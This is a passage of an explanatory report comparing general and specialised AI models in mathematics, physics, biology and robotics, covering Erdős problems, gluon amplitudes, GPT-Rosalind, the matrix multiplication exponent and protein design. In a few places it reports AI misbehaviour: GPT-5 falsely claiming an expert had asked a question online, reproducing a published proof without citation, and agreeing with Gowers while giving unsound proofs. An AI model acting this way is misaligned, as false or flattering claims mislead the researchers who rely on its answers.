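- a method for recovering a hidden parameter of a growing network from a single snapshot.

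The human share of the work varied a lot. For the inequality about trees, GPT-5 ran inside software designed for mathematical research and wrote the proof, which humans only lightly edited. For problem 848, GPT-5 supplied one important idea.

That problem is to find the largest set of whole numbers up to N in which ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for any a and b in the set, including when a and b are equal. One set with this property contains every number up to N that leaves remainder 7 when divided by 25. For example, 7 × 7 + 1 is 50, which is divisible by 5². These numbers make up 4% of all whole numbers, and Erdős asked whether any such set could be larger.

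People commenting on Bloom's website had already found that considering only cases where a equals b limits the set to about 10.5%. GPT-5 Pro suggested assuming that the set contains a number b with a remainder other than 7 or 18, and using b to restrict all the other numbers. This lowers the limit to about 5.5%. If b is also even, the limit falls to about 3.8%, which is less than 4%, so a set containing such a number cannot be the largest. The mathematicians described GPT-5 Pro's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". GPT-5 Pro made many errors when it tried to take the idea further, and the mathematicians worked through the remaining cases.

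In another case, GPT-5 misled two experts even though its proof was correct. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it about a kind of error-correcting code whose size depends on a number n. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments that the answer was about n, and falsely stated that one of them had asked the question on a website and received that answer. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that the answer was at least n/2. The researchers then found a construction showing that it was exactly n/2. They were excited to have settled a question that had interested them for years, until they learned that Noga Alon had published the result almost three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. GPT-5 had reproduced that proof without citing him. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it found Alon's paper.

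In a third case, Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who had joined OpenAI, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. The model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. He gave it a simpler version of the equation as a warm-up, asked again, and got the right answer. Lupsasca knew the first answer was wrong because he had already found the symmetries himself, but a researcher who hadn't might have stopped at that answer.

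Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because the researchers selected them to show what was possible and did not count all their attempts. Solving four open problems would be a 20% success rate if they had tried 20 and a 1% rate if they had tried 400, but the four write-ups would look the same. Bubeck and his co-authors mention some failures, including a few Erdős problems on which their research software made no progress. They also give one reason to think the rate was not tiny. The problem about trees was the first they tried outside the Erdős list, and the network problem was the first they tried from a collection posed at a conference on learning theory.

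Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, was less enthusiastic in the same collection. GPT-5 had saved him perhaps one to three hours by finding a proof he needed, and it quickly showed him why some of his ideas could not work. It had not yet contributed enough that he would expect a human colleague to ask for joint authorship. When he asked vaguer questions, it tended to agree with him and give unsound proofs.

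The collection also compares general models with AlphaEvolve, a more specialised Google system that searches for better solutions to problems where a computer can score each attempt. GPT-5 can take any kind of question, including questions whose answers nobody knows how to score. Bubeck and colleagues considered the two approaches complementary, a more modest view than that general models would replace specialised systems.

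### A formula for gluons

In February 2026 the team published a result that was not already in the literature. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, plus or minus. In the simplest kind of calculation, textbooks treated the amplitude as zero when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus.

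Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, showed an exception to the textbook argument that these amplitudes are zero. The argument depends on choosing a convenient reference direction. That choice stops working when the gluons line up in a special way called half-collinear, and the amplitude can then be nonzero.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) explained who did what. The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the six-gluon formula already had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, in the special case where one minus gluon decays into plus gluons. Once standard factors are removed, the amplitude in this case is always 1, −1 or 0. An internal version of GPT-5.2 then worked for about 12 hours,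 arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists checked it against a standard method for building amplitudes and several other known rules.

With real-valued momenta, the special alignment is possible only in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time, so the formula does not describe collisions in a particle accelerator. Theorists often study such settings to find hidden structure in their equations. OpenAI's announcement explained the alignment but left out Klein space, so a general reader could easily think that physicists had found a new process in nature.

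Physicists nevertheless took the result seriously. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study said he had been curious about these interactions for about fifteen years. He had long suspected that computers might automate the search for simple formulas, and thought this example "especially well-suited" to AI, which suggests that the method may not work so well on other kinds of problem. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic called the result "genuinely new" in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), but asked how far the method would generalise. It has generalised at least a little, since OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced a similar result in March for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Later, *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cited the gluon paper as confirming an earlier conjecture about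 where these amplitudes can be nonzero.

### Errors and the standard for acceleration

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected to a different paper, which Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University had published in *Physics Letters B*. Its main idea came from GPT-5, and OpenAI's leaders had promoted it. The paper proposed a test for nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics, in which adding two solutions together does not generally give another solution. Oppenheim argued that GPT-5 had instead supplied a test for nonlocal theories, in which an event in one place can immediately affect another. He compared this to asking for a COVID test and getting one for chickenpox. If he is right, GPT-5 made a mistake that neither Hsu nor the journal's reviewers caught.

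Weil answered his critics in a January 2026 interview, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*. He said that models were not yet ready to make groundbreaking discoveries, but that speeding up science did not require an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". Even finding forgotten answers would save researchers from struggling with already solved problems. On errors, he quoted a colleague who said that mathematicians trading ideas are wrong 90% of the time and still make progress. OpenAI was trying to make its models express less confidence, and was experimenting with feeding answers back to a model to criticise.

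This is a good reply to people who dismiss AI because it has not produced a revolution. It is less convincing against Oppenheim, who complained that a wrong idea had reached a journal. Bad suggestions do little harm when researchers can check them quickly, as they often can in mathematics, especially with proof-checking software. Where checking is slow, a model that produces plausible ideas faster than people can examine them may end up saving no time.

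OpenAI counted almost 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users, and the weekly number had grown by 47% during 2025. These figures show that many people found the models useful, but they are little evidence of how much more those people discovered.

### Prism, the dispersal and Warp Sciences

In January 2026 the team also released Prism, a free online workspace where scientists could write papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language common in mathematics and physics, with GPT-5.2 built in. In April OpenAI closed Prism, moved its work to Codex and dispersed the team among other research groups at the company. Weil left on 17 April, less than eight months after announcing OpenAI for Science.

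One reading is that OpenAI was retreating from a side project. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that the head of Sora, the company's AI video team, announced his departure on the same day, weeks after OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora. The company was reorganising a sprawling set of products, and a science team with its own writing tool was an obvious thing to cut. If OpenAI had considered the team essential, it would probably have tried harder to keep it together.

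The other reading is that science had become part of the main work. If the same training makes a model better at programming, mathematics and physics, OpenAI has little need for a separate science division. Its best scientific results had come from general models such as GPT-5.2, with physicists and mathematicians choosing the problems. OpenAI also kept investing in science. It announced the biology model GPT-Rosalind the day before Weil left, and its models made the mathematical discoveries of late 2026.

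Both readings can be true, since a company can drop a product and keep the research. Given the later results, absorption better describes what happened to the work in mathematics and theoretical physics. Laboratory science is harder to judge, because in its January report, OpenAI described the leading AI systems in chemistry and biology as hybrids, in which a general model plans the work and specialised models make the predictions.

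Weil's next company, Warp Sciences, works on this kind of science. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, reported that investors, including OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, valued it at $865 million in October 2026. Warp is building an automated laboratory for a slow stage of drug development, in which chemists make hundreds or thousands of versions of a promising molecule to improve its effect and reduce side effects. Weil said that frontier models had not yet changed this field the way they had changed software and mathematics, because it depends heavily on experiments and "the models need to see that data". Warp's chemists will therefore wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves while they work, and the company will train its own models on the recordings.

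Weil had not given up on general models, since one could also learn from such recordings if its developer had them. But he had run into the same shortage of data that Hassabis describes for narrow models. Nobody has yet collected data for most of chemists' lab work equivalent to the protein structures AlphaFold was trained on.

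## General and specialised models compared, April to December 2026

GPT-Rosalind, a model tuned for biology that OpenAI announced the day before Weil left, looks at first like a concession to specialised models. OpenAI explained in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that biologists lose time moving between papers, databases and experimental results. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI develops GPT-Rosalind for specialized biology research* (2026), Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, gave two more specific reasons: decades of genome sequencing and protein biochemistry have produced vast datasets, and biology has split into many subfields with their own techniques and jargon.

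The extra training brought only modest gains. On LABBench2, a test of research tasks such as finding papers and designing protocols, GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. A later version added the programming and tool-using skills of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares that version with GPT-5.5 on tests OpenAI designed. The new GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% to GPT-5.5's 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, 21.6% to 20.4% in genomics, and 63.2% to 55.8% on questions about laboratory protocols.

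OpenAI also kept GPT-Rosalind separate from ChatGPT to make access easier to restrict. A model that helps design medicines might also help design pathogens, so OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to organisations it has vetted.

Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* suggested that domain-specific models might be AI's next big phase. So far, GPT-Rosalind looks more like an extension of OpenAI's strategy of building general models than a departure from it. Most of its ability comes from the general models, and OpenAI used GPT-6.2, not GPT-Rosalind, for its most ambitious biology experiment, published in November. Still, OpenAI evidently thought that extra training in biology could improve on its general models.

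### Two thousand agents and a mouse brain

In the largest published use of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research used 1,946 agents to compare results from a mouse experiment with the scientific literature. The agents finished in 32 minutes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports that scientists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 genes linked to disease, then measured gene activity in about 7.7 million brain cells. The experiment produced far more results than a person could easily compare with the literature.

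One lead concerned the gene Dctn1. Disrupting it increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol, which suggested a possible link between cholesterol transport and the death of brain cells. Nobody has yet tested the idea in a laboratory.

The researchers tested whether many agents produced better reports than one. Experts compared 20 matched pairs of reports without knowing which system had written them. The experts preferred the many-agent version in 45 of 60 judgments and the single-agent version in 10, with five ties, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). On the largest job, the many agents cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. These results are good evidence for dividing up the work, but they do not show that the explanations were right. They also provide little evidence about the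 value of training a model for biology, because the comparison did not include a general model. The researchers' estimate that a person would need months to a year is based on assumed reading times.

### Mathematics and physics in autumn 2026

OpenAI's general models had their greatest scientific success in mathematics. On 28 August the company began training a new internal model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that by 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. In October OpenAI released 372 results, almost all from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

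OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published figures on how many problems the model had attempted, which it had not done in its 2025 case studies.

On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* then announced results on the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry and analysis, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used to argue that many problems have no fast solution. In physics, the model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted that proof in November. In their report, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human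 work behind the proof.

OpenAI describes the model that produced these results as an internal frontier model, not a mathematics model, and is working towards releasing it. The model therefore appears to be general-purpose, though outsiders cannot tell how much of its training was mathematical. Anthropic's models have produced comparable proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in November that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, on the 23rd of that month. The success comes from a way of building models that several companies share.

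### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, physics simulations and AI. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to divide each matrix into four blocks and multiply them using seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81 operations.

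Mathematicians write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone contains n^2 numbers. For n = 10,000, the exponents give these totals, ignoring constant factors:

| Method or limit | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | About 170 billion |
| Best known by 2024 | 2.371 | About 3 billion |
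| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 0.1 billion |

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how OpenAI's model settled the question of the exponent in two parts. On 2 October, OpenAI published a proof that 9/4 can be reached. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs or extended the result, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) sets out an algorithm.

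The second part, released on 24 November, proves by contradiction that no method can be faster. A faster method could repeatedly shrink networks that check whether all the items in a list are different, but a separate argument shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size.

The proof of the exponent has a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) records that an outside project rebuilt that version and that it passed two separate checking programs. The result will not speed up ordinary software, because constant factors can make a method with a better exponent slower at every practical input size.

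The paper's argument about lists also gives the first proof that a problem of this kind needs circuits that grow faster than the length of the list. OpenAI had missed this result, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported that two outside mathematicians noticed it after publication. The oversight fits OpenAI's description of such manuscripts as "raw research data".

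### Why proofs suit these models

*OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs roil the field* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that experts think AI could be revolutionary for mathematics, but only if it supplies the proof. A proof lets mathematicians check the answer without trusting the model, while an answer alone leaves them with the hard part, which is proving it.

That helps during training, when a proof checker can grade huge numbers of attempts with little compute, and afterwards, when a model can make many attempts at a problem and keep only those that pass. A model that is wrong 99 times out of 100 is still very useful if a computer can find the one correct proof. People must still make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but working without a checker is worse. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean version after a sign error came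 to light.

In a laboratory, someone has to make each molecule, pay for the materials and wait for the result. The measurement may be noisy, and it covers only the property the experiment was designed to measure. The model may also start with less of the information it needs than it would in mathematics, where a problem comes with its definitions and earlier theorems are in print. How a new protein behaves in a living cell depends on facts that may not have been measured yet.

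### The protein experiments

On 24 November OpenAI published tests of its general models in protein design, the field where narrow models had done best. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* introduced a preprint with the subtitle "Beyond Specialized Models". The preprint's main laboratory experiment was to design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on another protein. If that protein carries a signal in a disease, a minibinder might block the signal.

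Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives most of the procedure:

1. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of a target protein. It considered how a small protein might attach, and wrote and ran ordinary code to work out a suitable shape.
2. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, chose a sequence of amino acids for each shape.
3. Two specialised structure predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, screened the candidates.
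4. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of the designs and measured whether they bound to their targets.

Thirty-five bound to their targets, a hit rate of 10.9%. All five targets had at least one binder: IL-17A had 18, VEGF-A 8, PD-L1 5, IL-7Rα 3 and TrkA 1. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of targets.

The obvious comparison is with RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes. Its original study, published in *Nature* in 2023, reported a hit rate of 19% across five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the preprint, includes OpenAI's reply that hit rates depend on how strictly researchers screen designs beforehand and on what they count as binding. OpenAI is right that these choices matter, and the two studies also used different targets. But these differences don't show that the preprint's 10.9% was the better result.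 To compare the two models properly, researchers would need to test shapes from both against the same targets, using the same screening and laboratory test.

GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a molecule that already bound its target. When it wrote new sequences for known structures, 85% of its designs for the protein MDM2 bound, as did 62% of those for VEGF-A. The median VEGF-A sequence differed from the original binder in half of its amino acids. The model also redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 versions (70%) still bound. For fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) did. An existing antibody already has a shape that fits its target, so the model doesn't have to work out most of the difficult geometry.

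OpenAI also ran 14 kinds of task on computers alone, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary. Three of them show how uneven the results were:

| Task | OpenAI model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment (MotifBench) | Unreleased internal model, 43.7% | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
| Predict how a small molecule sits on a protein (PoseBusters) | GPT-6.2, 93% | DiffDock-L, 50% |
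| Predict a whole structure from its sequence (1 is a perfect match) | Unreleased internal model, 0.38 | ESMFold2, 0.93 |

Customers can't use the model that scored highest on MotifBench, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2's score may partly reflect memorisation, because the test structures were public and could have been in the models' training data.

The last row covers predicting protein shapes, the task that made AlphaFold famous, and the general model did far worse on it than the specialised one. The general model can design proteins even though it can't predict their shapes. A designer can choose simple, regular shapes whose geometry is easy to calculate, while a predictor has to find the one shape that evolution produced, which probably explains some of the difference.

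General models have one advantage that these scores don't measure. A researcher can tell GPT-6.2 in ordinary language how many coils a protein should have, or which amino acid to bury where two proteins meet, and OpenAI reports that the model follows such instructions almost perfectly.

凤凰网 noted that the general model works without specialised models only in the first half of the minibinder process, and suggested that the preprint might interest investors more than medicinal chemists. The second remark is a little harsh, since it is new for a general model to do this. But Faisal points out that the preprint gives no figures for the proteins' binding strength, potency or toxicity, all of which a drug developer would need.

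### Specialised models and mixed systems

Specialised AI has come closer than general models to producing a medicine. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient had received rentosertib, its drug for lung scarring, in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Axios noted in April that no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had got through Phase 3. That is still true, since the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Much of specialised AI's lead comes from an earlier start, because drugs take so long to test that a molecule designed by GPT-6.2 could not have reached Phase 3 yet.

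Developers of newer specialised models are also trying to overcome the shortage of data. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, says the model it describes in *Bloom* needs a fraction of the usual data with no loss of performance. It hopes the model will help find new targets for gene therapy. If other fields can do the same, fewer of them will have to wait for a data collection like the one used to train AlphaFold.

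Many researchers don't have to choose between general and specialised models, because they can combine the two, as OpenAI described in its January report. The general model might read about a disease, pick a target, get protein shapes from one tool and sequences from another, have a structure predictor score the results, and use those scores to decide what to try next. OpenAI's free life sciences plugin connects its models to more than 50 databases and tools for this purpose. Anthropic has tried a more complete version, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview ran design campaigns of 24 to 48 hours against 16 protein targets, working from one set of written instructions. The models installed and ran open-source design tools themselves, with no human input into any design decision.

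Aguirre had proposed that engineers link narrow tools into larger systems that people oversee. A mixed system gives much of the engineer's job to an agent, restoring the autonomy he wanted to limit. It also makes the strategies harder to compare, because improving either the structure predictor or the planner improves the whole system. For now, the general model depends heavily on the predictor, as the gap between 0.38 and 0.93 shows.

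### The robotics team

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to robots in November, when it disbanded its separate robotics team. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the robotics researchers joined the main research group, while the hardware and applied staff joined the larger product organisation. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers had expected to base robot control on models like its video generator, Sora, which has to represent how objects move. A spokesperson told Shao that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, had since turned out to work on robots directly.

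Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the decision to mean that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem". Money may have mattered too, since OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and Altman had told staff to give up "side quests". The company had also closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, partly because it had too little robot data, and started again in 2024. The new decision is good evidence of what OpenAI believes about robotics, but weaker evidence that the belief is right, because the company gave Shao no test results comparing GPT-6 Astra with a model built for robots. OpenAI still plans a humanoid robot, which Altman wants to show publicly in 2027.

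### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. OpenAI's survey covered more than 1,800 scientists. A larger sample makes the average more precise, but it doesn't show whether respondents judge their own time correctly. An hour saved on writing or programming also doesn't necessarily lead to an hour's worth of discovery. And a chemist who credits "AI" with the saving may be thinking of ChatGPT, a structure predictor or both, so these averages can't show whether general or specialised models help more.

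Codreanu and colleagues' most useful finding is that about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The mouse-brain project had the same problem. Its agents produced their leads in 32 minutes, but the laboratory work on them has yet to be done.
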